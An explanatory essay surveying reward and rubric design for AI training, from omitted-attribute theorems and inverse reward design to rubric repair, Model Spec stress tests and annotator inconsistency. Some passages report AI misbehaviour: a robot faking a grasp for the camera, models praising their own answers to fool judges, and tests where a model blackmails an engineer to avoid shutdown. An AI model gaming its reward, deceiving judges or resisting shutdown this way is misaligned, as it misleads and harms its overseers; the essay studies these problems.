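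A designer can at least run the crash test on many pairs of drives at once. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, including Booth and Knox, 2025) turns the test into a score. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs on which a person and the reward agree, minus the number on which they differ, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, if a reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, a car with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash averages 4, which is more than it would get for staying parked. A person would probably rank that gamble below staying parked. These four options make six pairs, and the person and the reward agree on the other five, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

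Eleven practitioners choosing between pairs of rewards for the hungry, thirsty robot picked the better one 93% of the time with this score, against 65% when they saw only the rewards. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), practitioners set eight weights for a simulated Moon landing. Rewards from the six people who saw the score led to landings on the target 63% of the time, against 20% for the five who didn't. These groups were tiny, and both adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average. The method also needs someone to rank the examples first, and a fault that appears in none of the examples won't affect the score.

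### What an omission costs

The better the training works, the more a missing term can matter. Suppose a person cares about four things and has 100 units of some resource to divide between them. Each thing is worth ln x when it receives x units, so the first few units matter most. An even split is worth 4 ln 25, or about 12.9, and no other split is worth more. Now suppose that the reward lists only two of the four. Training raises the reward by moving resources from the other two:

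| Units for each listed thing | Units for each omitted thing | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 6.44 | 12.88 |
| 40 | 10 | 7.38 | 11.98 |
| 49 | 1 | 7.78 | 7.78 |
| 49.99 | 0.01 | 7.82 | −1.39 |
| 49.9999 | 0.0001 | 7.82 | −10.60 |

The person loses less than one point from the first large transfer. The reward barely changes between the last two rows, but the true value falls by more than nine points. It can fall without limit, because ln x goes to negative infinity as x approaches zero.

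Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this happens. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but physical limits force trade-offs between them. The reward function is fixed, increases with the attributes it lists and does not depend on the others. The system pushes the reward towards its highest attainable value.

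Their theorem depends on whether, for every level of value, the achievable states of the world that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. If the condition holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, the true value ends up below any given level. If it doesn't hold, a system can maximise some incomplete reward without this happening. The example above meets the condition if we measure each attribute by its logarithm, which the budget limits from above and nothing limits from below.

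Small changes to the example remove the disaster. If each thing is worth √x instead of ln x, giving everything to the two listed things only reduces the total from 20, for the even split, to about 14. That is still better than starting with 10 units on each thing and 60 unused, which is worth about 12.6. If each thing is worth simply x, every split of the 100 units is worth 100, and the omission does no harm. So a designer needs to know how bad the worst value of a forgotten attribute would be. Neglecting elegance when explaining a diagnosis makes the answer a little worse, but neglecting the dose of the tablets could do more harm than the rest of the answer does good.

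The theorem also doesn't establish how much training it takes before the harm outweighs the benefit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the reward includes only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement. Well-being, which they leave out, would be extremely hard to measure. In their simulation the true value rises at first, so a company that checked its results early would have good reason to think the reward was working. The true value then levels off and falls below where it started. The same eventually happens with any other pair of the four.

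They consider two remedies. The first is to require the system to keep every omitted attribute as it is. Any gain in reward is then a real gain, but it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second is to revise the reward regularly so that it always covers whatever currently matters most. In the table, when the omitted attributes are down to one unit each, an extra unit of one of them is worth about 0.69, while an extra unit of a listed attribute is worth only 0.02, so the reward should be revised to cover the omitted ones. Regular revision works if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revisions, and leaves people able to make them.

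### Reading a reward as evidence

Lawyers and economists know this problem from contracts, which also can't cover every situation. Some events are hard to foresee, some terms cost too much to draft, and others are impossible to enforce. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the comparison in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). Suppose a firm pays a worker to carry boxes across a room, and one day there is a vase in the way. The worker walks round it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because they know that their employer, their colleagues and, if necessary, a court would blame them for breaking it. A robot that gets a point per box has no such knowledge, and it loses no points for knocking the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that longer contracts are only part of the answer, and that AI systems will need some way to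 work out the terms that people leave implied.

Inverse reward design is an attempt to do this mathematically. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed it in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The system treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and asks which true rewards would have led a reasonably competent designer to write it:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

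V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the environments the designer had in mind, and β sets how reliably designers pick rewards that work well there.

For example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and never thinks of lava because there is none on the practice maps. The true reward for crossing lava might be −10, 0 or 10. All three produce the same behaviour on the practice maps, so V is the same for each, and the robot can't infer from the written reward which is correct. A new map then offers a shortcut across lava that saves 3 points. If the three possibilities are equally likely, their average is 0, so a robot that uses the average expects to gain 3 points and takes the shortcut. A robot that plans for the worst case expects 3 − 10 = −7 and goes round. The robot therefore needs caution as well as inference, but one that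 is cautious about everything unfamiliar will also avoid harmless things such as a new rug.

Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, since many of their participants wrote rewards that worked in the easy layout and failed in the hard one. But five of the 30 rewards failed in the easy layout too, and those five would lead to wrong inferences in a system built on the assumption that designers get the familiar cases right.

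Designers can also write a separate reward for each environment. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, treated these rewards as evidence and inferred one reward that accounts for them all. In user studies on a grid world and a robot arm, this was faster and easier than tuning a single reward to work in every environment, and it produced better results. It helped most when each environment involved only part of the problem.

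### The backflip

People can also avoid writing a formula. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. An annotator watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, and the researchers fitted a reward model to these choices. The training needed about 900 comparisons, which took the annotator less than an hour.

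For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand. It made the robot flip, but they found the result much less elegant. They tested only one movement and were judging their own work, so this is weak evidence that comparisons beat hand-written rewards in general.

Annotators can also judge only what they see. In another of the team's experiments, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers then added lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

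## Why written criteria stay incomplete

Ordinary language can express preferences that nobody could write as a formula. A rubric for the father's diagnosis can include "leaves him no more frightened than the facts warrant", and a judge model can try to apply that without anyone defining fear in numbers. But someone still has to think of the criterion and word it so that the grader interprets it as intended. Both are hard to do before seeing any answers.

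### Finding the criteria by grading

People need criteria to grade outputs, but they often discover their criteria by grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this problem criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check a language model's outputs automatically. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the developer can edit. The developer then marks some outputs as good or bad, while the tool writes several automatic checks for each criterion and keeps the ones that best match those marks.

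Nine developers tried it, nearly all on the same task, in which a model had to pick out named entities such as Nike from 100 tweets. Five of the nine changed their criteria as they went along, in two ways:

- They wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output.
- They reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing what the model produced, they wanted to require only that most were.

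Some outputs raised questions that a developer had not considered. All nine developers had a rule against hashtags, but the model sometimes returned "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and one had to decide whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable without the symbol. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the developer said. Another twice marked an output as bad despite not believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks. A reward fitted to those marks would reflect a standard that the developer had apparently given up.

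Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because the developers were adapting them to the outputs they saw, and a new model or a reworded prompt would produce different outputs. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they see which mistakes their students make. The study had only nine participants, who had little time to repeat the process, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not how long it lasts.

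Criteria don't always improve when people revise them after reading answers. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services. Each wrote criteria for answers to three requests, first from the request alone and then again after reading three answers to it. Some of the later criteria fixed omissions. One dietitian read an answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, and added that answers should include neither. Other criteria mostly described what the answers already did. After reading an answer that began by calling a breakfast cereal a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should give the verdict right away.

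Before reading any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand. Afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. Readability matters to patients, so the dietitians may have discovered something real, or they may just have been reacting to the three answers they saw. Szymanski and colleagues raise this doubt and compare the second possibility to overfitting. They recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any outputs and review them afterwards, but they didn't test whether this makes grades more accurate. One test would be to apply the new criteria to answers that nobody had looked at while writing them.

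The study also asked five language models to write criteria, and they had the same problem more severely. After reading the answers, they mostly turned what the answers already said into requirements. Unlike the people, they didn't add criteria for what was missing or wrong. One model's criteria required answers to explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term.

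In practice, careful designers both write criteria in advance and revise them after seeing outputs. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for the 77 everyday tasks in *EverydayBench*. At least three people worked on each task, and the criteria included things a user would expect without asking, such as advice on cold weather for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota. The researchers tried the criteria on good and bad trial outputs and revised them until valid alternatives passed and known failures lost points. They then fixed the criteria before testing any AI agents.

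### A spreadsheet that looks right

Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, tried to automate this kind of revision. Their example is a user with a small sales workbook who asks an assistant to add a Total column to the sheet for the third quarter and leave the other sheets unchanged. The obvious rubric has three criteria: the column exists, each total is the sum of that row's monthly figures, and no other sheet is modified. Three attempts at the task then get these verdicts:

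| Attempt | Column exists | Sums correct | Other sheets unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a sum formula in each row | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Calculates the same totals and pastes them in as fixed numbers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Writes the formulas, but also restyles a header on another sheet | Pass | Pass | Depends on the judge |

The pasted totals will be wrong as soon as someone corrects a monthly figure, but they score as well as the formulas. The rubric also doesn't specify whether restyling a header counts as modifying a sheet. People reading the rubric can easily miss both faults until they compare the three attempts side by side.

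Hasanbeig and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, distinguish four defects that a comparison of attempts can reveal:

- A criterion is unfair if it fails attempts that do what the user wanted. An example would be a criterion that insists on one particular formula when another gives the same live total.
- A rubric is incomplete if attempts differ in a way that matters and no criterion covers the difference, as with the pasted totals.
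- A criterion is non-discriminative if every attempt gets the same verdict on it. This is only a warning sign, because all the attempts may have met an essential requirement.
- A criterion is non-checkable if the evidence doesn't settle the verdict, so that the judge may decide differently next time. The header is an example.

In their procedure, a judge model grades each attempt on each criterion and cites its evidence. A second model checks for the four defects, and a third rewrites the faulty criteria. The cycle repeats until the rubric passes the check or the procedure reaches its limit on rounds.

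The researchers tested RubricCraft's rubrics on 259 tasks from SpreadsheetBench v2, a set of business spreadsheet tasks with reference solutions. The median task has 142 cells to get right and more than 6,000 to leave unchanged. Three models attempted every task, producing 777 workbooks. The researchers counted a workbook as wrong if fewer than 80% of its target cells matched the reference, and 312 were wrong. For comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote a rubric for each task from only the request and the original workbook. The same judge model graded every workbook with both sets of rubrics. It passed 42.6% of the wrong workbooks with the rubrics written from the task alone, and 29.5% with RubricCraft's.

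Comparing attempts doesn't explain this improvement, however. The rubrics behind the 29.5% drew on only one model's attempt at each task. The model that wrote them also had a more carefully engineered prompt, and it saw how the reference solution differed from the original workbook, which is like writing a marking scheme with the answer key on the desk. A further experiment separates these influences. The judge graded GPT-6 Astra's workbooks for 242 of the tasks three times with each of four kinds of rubric, and 105 of these workbooks were wrong:

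| Rubric | Wrong workbooks passed |
|---|---|
| Written from the task alone | 47.3% |
| RubricCraft's first draft, before any repair | 32.7% |
| Draft repaired using one model's attempt | 32.1% |
| Draft repaired using three models' attempts | 40.6% |

The first draft achieved nearly all of the improvement. Repairing it with attempts from three models, the method the paper argues for, led the judge to pass more wrong workbooks. Part of the reason is that some reference solutions were wrong, so some of the "wrong" workbooks may have been right. AI reviewers examined 19 repairs that only the three-model comparison had prompted. They judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful, and found errors in the reference solution for 11 of the 19 tasks. Some repairs also told the judge to accept a mistake that all three models had made, which comparing their attempts could not reveal. This is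 overfitting of the kind that Szymanski and colleagues describe.

The repairs raised the share of required corrections that the rubrics covered from 38.5% to 48.6% on the 27 repaired tasks where the researchers could measure this, which still leaves out more than half. Longer rubrics can cover more of the corrections but also contain more mistakes. The rubrics written from the task alone were almost five times as long as RubricCraft's and covered more of the required corrections (57% against 46%), but they also contradicted 14% of the benchmark's requirements, against 2.6% for RubricCraft's.

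### Adding criteria during training

Training against a rubric changes a model's outputs, so a rubric that was adequate at the start can become inadequate. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this, but one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, so training does not favour the useful addition. Training can also encourage tricks that nobody thought to penalise. In earlier work on rubric rewards, models learned to praise their own answers with phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often fooled the judge.

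Rezaei and colleagues propose to remedy gaps in the rubric by extending it throughout training. At each training step, they take eight pairs of answers to a request, with one answer in each pair from the current model and the other from an earlier version. A second language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After duplicates are merged, this adds about eight criteria to an average of 10 to 18 human-written ones.

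They also show mathematically why omissions matter. Suppose that what people want is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, and that the rubric includes only some of them. Then

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ S · W

Here g_U is the average direction in which the complete list would push the model at one training step, and g_R is the direction in which the actual rubric pushes it. W is the total weight of the missing criteria, ignoring signs, and S measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to changes in its settings. If the limewater rubric lacks a bonus of 3 for the useful remark and a penalty of 2 for the irrelevant one, W is 5, and adding the bonus reduces it to 2. The formula gives an upper limit on the error, so the actual error may be much smaller. Adding a criterion lowers this limit only if the criterion belongs on the complete list. The argument assumes that such a list exists, which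 Shankar and colleagues question.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with different rubrics. For AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the table gives the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to another model's. For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it gives the percentage of correct answers after a separate training run on expert material.

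| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Plus criteria drawn from pairs | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Pairs worked better than single answers on all four measures. The gain over fixed rubrics on AlpacaEval was almost 9 points, but only 2.4 after adjustment for length, so much of it probably comes from longer answers, which judge models tend to favour.

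The most useful evidence on overfitting comes from requests that the researchers kept out of training and scored with rubrics people had written in advance. Adding criteria from pairs raised the score from 61.0 to 63.2 on general requests and from 39.2 to 41.5 on expert ones. So the criteria found during training also improved answers by standards that weren't based on the model's outputs. The improvement is modest and comes from one small model.

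### Contradictions in the Model Spec

People can at least check a rubric for a single request against attempts at that request, but a document such as Anthropic's constitution applies to every request, so nobody can check it case by case. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, combines general principles, such as "assume best intentions", with specific rules and worked examples.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faults in the Model Spec, then the only detailed public document of its kind. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that makes it hard to serve both values. In one example, a user who is about to address the board wants a paragraph stating, without caveats, that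 moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. Adding variants in which the user leans towards one value or the other brought the total to more than 410,000 scenarios.

Twelve models from four companies answered them, and a judge model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The researchers reasoned that if models trained on the same document give very different answers, the document may be unclear at that point. They then gave three judge models the full Model Spec and asked whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with it. A majority of the judges had to flag an answer, as either non-compliant or ambiguous, for it to count against the model. Each row of the table covers 1,000 scenarios:

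| Scenarios | All five answers passed | All five answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Answers of the OpenAI models differed widely | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The judges flagged all five answers as breaking the rules in 9.7% of the scenarios where the answers differed most, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. If five different approaches to a request all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. For example, answering some requests could help a legitimate researcher but also help someone cause harm. Refusing goes against "assume best intentions", while answering goes against the safety rules. The Model Spec doesn't list these particular risks among its restrictions.

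Not every flagged case is a contradiction, though. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues see this as a conflict between the Model Spec's accuracy requirement and its instruction to present any point on the spectrum of opinion. They note that in one of the document's examples, the model writes a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. One could equally conclude that the document is clear enough and the models failed to follow it.

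Other passages are ambiguous. A parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that avoids evolution and climate change, and the model wrote a detailed one without them. One judge model, OpenAI's o3, found that this complied, because the curriculum contained nothing false. Another, Claude 4 Sonnet, considered the omission itself a breach of factual accuracy. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges reached the same verdict between 68% and 77% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.42. (Human annotators also read the same criterion differently.)

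The Model Spec also has gaps like the one in the spreadsheet rubric. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon from household items, all five models declined to explain how to make a firearm. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe while others only refused, but the judges found every answer compliant. A reward that only measured compliance would not encourage the assistant to offer these suggestions.

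The researchers designed the scenarios to force a conflict, so these percentages don't measure how often the Model Spec fails in ordinary use. They also depend heavily on the judges. If one judge's objection is enough to flag an answer, the 9.7% rises to 49.4%.

### Giving reasons instead of cases

The best reply is that a document doesn't need to cover every case if the reader understands its purpose. A cleaner told only to put out a warning sign after mopping may leave spilled oil unmarked, but one who knows that the sign is there because people slip will mark the oil too. Employers rely on this kind of unstated understanding when a contract is incomplete, and explaining the reasons behind a rule might give an AI system some of it.

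*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests done at Anthropic, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. Each test puts the model in a fictional situation where it has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Before any training for these situations, the model misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant that never took the unethical option in very similar situations, which reduced the rate only to 15%.

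The researchers then generated new examples with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant acted just as well in these examples as before, but it now explained its actions in terms of honesty, rules and human oversight. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

The most efficient training material, in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, was quite different from the tests. It worked as well as the largest set of direct examples with about 1/28 of the text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Nearly all the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the relevant section of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

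The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the constitution doesn't directly mention such scenarios. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models later trained on the same examples adopted different values after first studying different specifications. So good examples leave open what a model should learn from them, and stating the reasons behind them can help settle it.

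This is encouraging, but it doesn't produce a complete reward function. Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate text, which required no scoring. The benefits did survive later reinforcement learning, but that stage still needed a reward. Kutasov and colleagues write that aligning the most capable models will also require a way to keep rewards consistent with the constitution. In one of their own experiments, using the reward model from Claude's RLHF training to choose the examples of good behaviour gave worse results than the 15% they got by checking only that the assistant had declined. They suspect that the reward model itself was bad at identifying the right behaviour in such situations.

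It is also unclear how far the reasons carry over. The main tests covered three kinds of misconduct (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), and the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. They acknowledge that the methods may work less well as models become more capable, though they have seen no sign of this.

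## Inconsistent judgements by the same person

People can compare answers without writing down everything they want, but a reward based on their choices is only as stable as those choices. Decades before anyone trained a language model on human choices, researchers had found several reasons why one person's judgements conflict, and each distorts a reward differently.

### Answers without opinions

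A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no view on the matter. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, using a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had chosen sides at random.

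Converse compared people's answers to the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and found that the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers as well as the 1958 answers did. If people's opinions had been drifting, the 1958 answers should have predicted better. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, the data almost perfectly fitted a simple model in which some people never changed their answer and everyone else answered at random. The model fitted other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small third group who really had changed their minds.

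The simple model gives a rough estimate of how many people had a view. If a share s of them did and the rest tossed coins, the share taking the same side twice would be s + (1 − s)/2. Setting this to 0.65 gives s = 0.3. In a third interview, coin-tossers who gave the same answer again by luck would make up 17.5% of everyone asked. So more than a third of the 47.5% who looked consistent would have no opinion. Repeating a question once or twice therefore fails to identify many of the people without one.

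Converse argued against blaming badly written questions, because people who cared enough about a subject to raise it unprompted gave much steadier answers about it. Comparing two explanations of heart failure is easier than having an opinion on electricity policy, because the annotator has both texts on the screen. But an annotator who can't tell which explanation is better still has to click on one, and that click looks the same as one that reflects a real preference.

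### Choices that go round in a circle

Random answers tend to cancel out, but a person can also follow a definite rule and make choices that no set of rewards can match. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported that people predictably make such choices under certain conditions. One such rule is to ignore small differences in one quality and decide by another.

An annotator might prefer the shorter of two answers unless their accuracy differs by 8 points or more, in which case they prefer the more accurate one. Suppose answer A is 90% accurate and 300 words long, B is 85% accurate and 200 words long, and C is 80% accurate and 100 words long. The annotator prefers B to A and C to B, but A to C, so no reward that gives each answer a single score can match all three preferences.

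| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 5 points | B, the shorter |
| B or C | 5 points | C, the shorter |
| A or C | 10 points | A, the more accurate |

If an annotator prefers answer B to A, C to B and A to C, no reward can match all three choices, because A's reward would have to be higher than itself. These choices break transitivity, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. With one comparison of each pair, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when all three answers have the same score, which gives an average penalty of 0.69. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C fit the first two choices better but the third much worse, raising the average penalty to 0.92. The fitted scores are therefore the same as they would be for an indifferent annotator, although this annotator would make the same three choices every time.

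The problem is worse if the developers collect only the first two comparisons. The reward model then ranks C above B and B above A, so it wrongly predicts that the annotator will prefer C to A. Each small sacrifice of accuracy looks like an improvement, and nothing in the data indicates where to stop.

Researchers disagree about whether people really have circular preferences. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that Tversky's finding stayed controversial because the statistical analysis didn't allow each participant to have a different true ranking. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders the original data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argues that there is still no unambiguous evidence of circular preferences. Birnbaum (2010) tested threshold rules for choices between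 gambles and found few people whose choices fitted any of them.

An annotator who switches between consistent rankings can appear to have circular preferences. Suppose an annotator ranks three options, from best to worst, as C-B-A, B-A-C and A-C-B, each a third of the time. This person will pick B over A, C over B, and A over C, each two times in three. Group votes can be circular for the same reason. Stable circular preferences may well be rare, but a reward model can get the same contradictory data from someone who merely wavers.

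### When the question changes the answer

In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 261 male students choose between pairs of bets and later price each bet separately. One bet in each pair was more likely to win and the other offered a bigger prize, such as a 90% chance of $4 against a 30% chance of $12. Students who chose the safer bet often named a higher price for the other one.

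People sometimes choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they rejected. Lichtenstein and Slovic think this happens because people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough, whereas they have no such starting point when choosing. Their later paper, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, reports the same reversals among casino customers in Las Vegas.

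Some developers ask annotators to compare two answers, while others ask them to rate each answer separately. These methods could lead the same person to favour different answers. This could happen if, when rating explanations, the person starts from something easy to turn into a number, such as how many facts each one contains. It isn't obvious which method reveals what the person wants.

Even the wording of a question can change the answer. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research for AI developers and cites Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's finding that people choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". An annotator judging a response about the father's diagnosis should care about such wording, because one version may frighten him more. But the annotator's verdict shouldn't depend on whether the question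 on the form is "Is this response helpful?" or "Does this response assist the user effectively?"

Slovic argued in 1995 that findings like these have a common explanation, which is that people mostly construct their preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. For example, an annotator who cares about both gentleness and accuracy may judge a diagnosis by its gentleness after reading a needlessly alarming one, but by its accuracy after reading one with a wrong dose, so the order of the tasks affects the judgement.

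A preference that varies can still be worth learning. If someone picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts, the Bradley–Terry model turns this into a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a gap is defensible when the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently, but object when the variation comes from something irrelevant, such as an answer's position on the screen.

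The position of an option can strongly affect whether people choose it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who laid out four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. If an annotator with no real preference picks the right-hand answer 75% of the time, shuffling the sides averages out the bias, and the reward model learns no gap between the two models' answers. But if one model's answers always appear on the right, the reward model learns a gap of 1.1 from position alone. Collecting more comparisons in the same way won't remove this systematic error.

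### Testing for a real preference

Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check whether annotators' responses express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They sort responses into four kinds and recommend a treatment for each:

- Non-attitudes carry no information about what people value, so developers should drop them or give them less weight.
- Constructed preferences carry some information, but it may not apply in other contexts. Better questions can help.
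- Measurement artefacts come from the procedure, for instance when an annotator misreads the task. Developers should repair the procedure or screen the annotators.
- Genuine preferences belong in the training data, even if the person hasn't fully settled them.

A single click doesn't reveal which kind it is, so the tests ask for a judgement twice and change something that shouldn't matter:

| Test | What changes | What a conflict suggests |
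|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Only the time | A non-attitude |
| Framing | The wording | A constructed preference |
| Order | Which answer comes first | Haste, or too much reliance on the first answer |
| Cross-item | The example, but not the value at stake | No coherent position on that value |

When an annotator rates items from 0 to 100, their consistency can be scored as the share of repeated items whose two ratings lie within 15 points of each other. If the ratings of five repeated items differ by 2, 7, 12, 25 and 60 points, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. When the annotator chooses between two answers instead, the score can be the share of repeats on which they make the same choice, and choosing at random would give 0.5 on average. Repeated questions can therefore serve as a quality check, though they require some extra annotation.

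Data can pass all the consistency tests and still not measure what the developer intended. Two annotators may each be perfectly consistent but judge different qualities, because one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other always takes it to mean comforting.

### Greetings and reactors

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing collections of ratings. The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers to rate at each turn.

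The second collection comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. An example marked each end of the scale, with a question about the weather in Seattle at the harmless end.

Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed to repeat questions, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched both collections for near-repeats. They used a program to convert each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 means the closest possible match. They kept pairs that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's ratings differed by 15 points or more, which happened in 19.9% of the pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms.

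Both percentages overstate the problem. The paper's breakdown of PRISM begins with 136 inconsistent pairs, of which 135 involved identical requests but only 65 involved identical answers. So in most of them the person had given different scores to different answers, which may have been quite right. Requiring the same model as well left 44 cases, and the researchers classified these by hand:

| Classification | Cases | Example | Ratings by one person |
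|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing that no insurrection leader can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

It's hard to see how a stable preference could produce ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting. But the ratings may have depended on what the other models wrote, since a plain greeting could be the best reply in one group and the worst in another. The classification is also somewhat circular, because the researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes, and generic content was part of their definition of a non-attitude. They concede that others might classify borderline cases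 differently, and that 44 cases chosen for being inconsistent can't show how common each kind is.

In some of the 44 cases, the person may have rated two identical replies at the same time. From the second turn on, PRISM participants rated two replies from the same model, and short replies can be identical. "Do you want to change the topic?" sounds like it came from the middle of a conversation, so the person who gave it 90 and 59 probably saw both copies at once. Some people may have assumed that the task called for two different scores.

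In a robustness check in the same paper, 56.4% of similar pairs were inconsistent for the median PRISM annotator, much higher than 19.9%. The two figures seem to come from very different sets of pairs. If the 136 inconsistent pairs are 19.9% of the first set, it contains about 680 pairs. The robustness check used 43,933 pairs, and 54.9% of them were inconsistent, which is close to the median per person.

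Most pairs in the larger set are probably different models' answers to the same opening message, because PRISM's totals imply about 42,000 such pairs. A participant who sees one good answer and one bad one ought to rate them differently. Consistent with this explanation, the share of inconsistent pairs barely changed, from 54.0% to 54.8%, when the researchers raised the required similarity from 0.6 to 1. If the measure captures inconsistency, more similar pairs should get more similar ratings. So the 56.4% isn't good evidence that typical annotators contradict themselves more than half the time.

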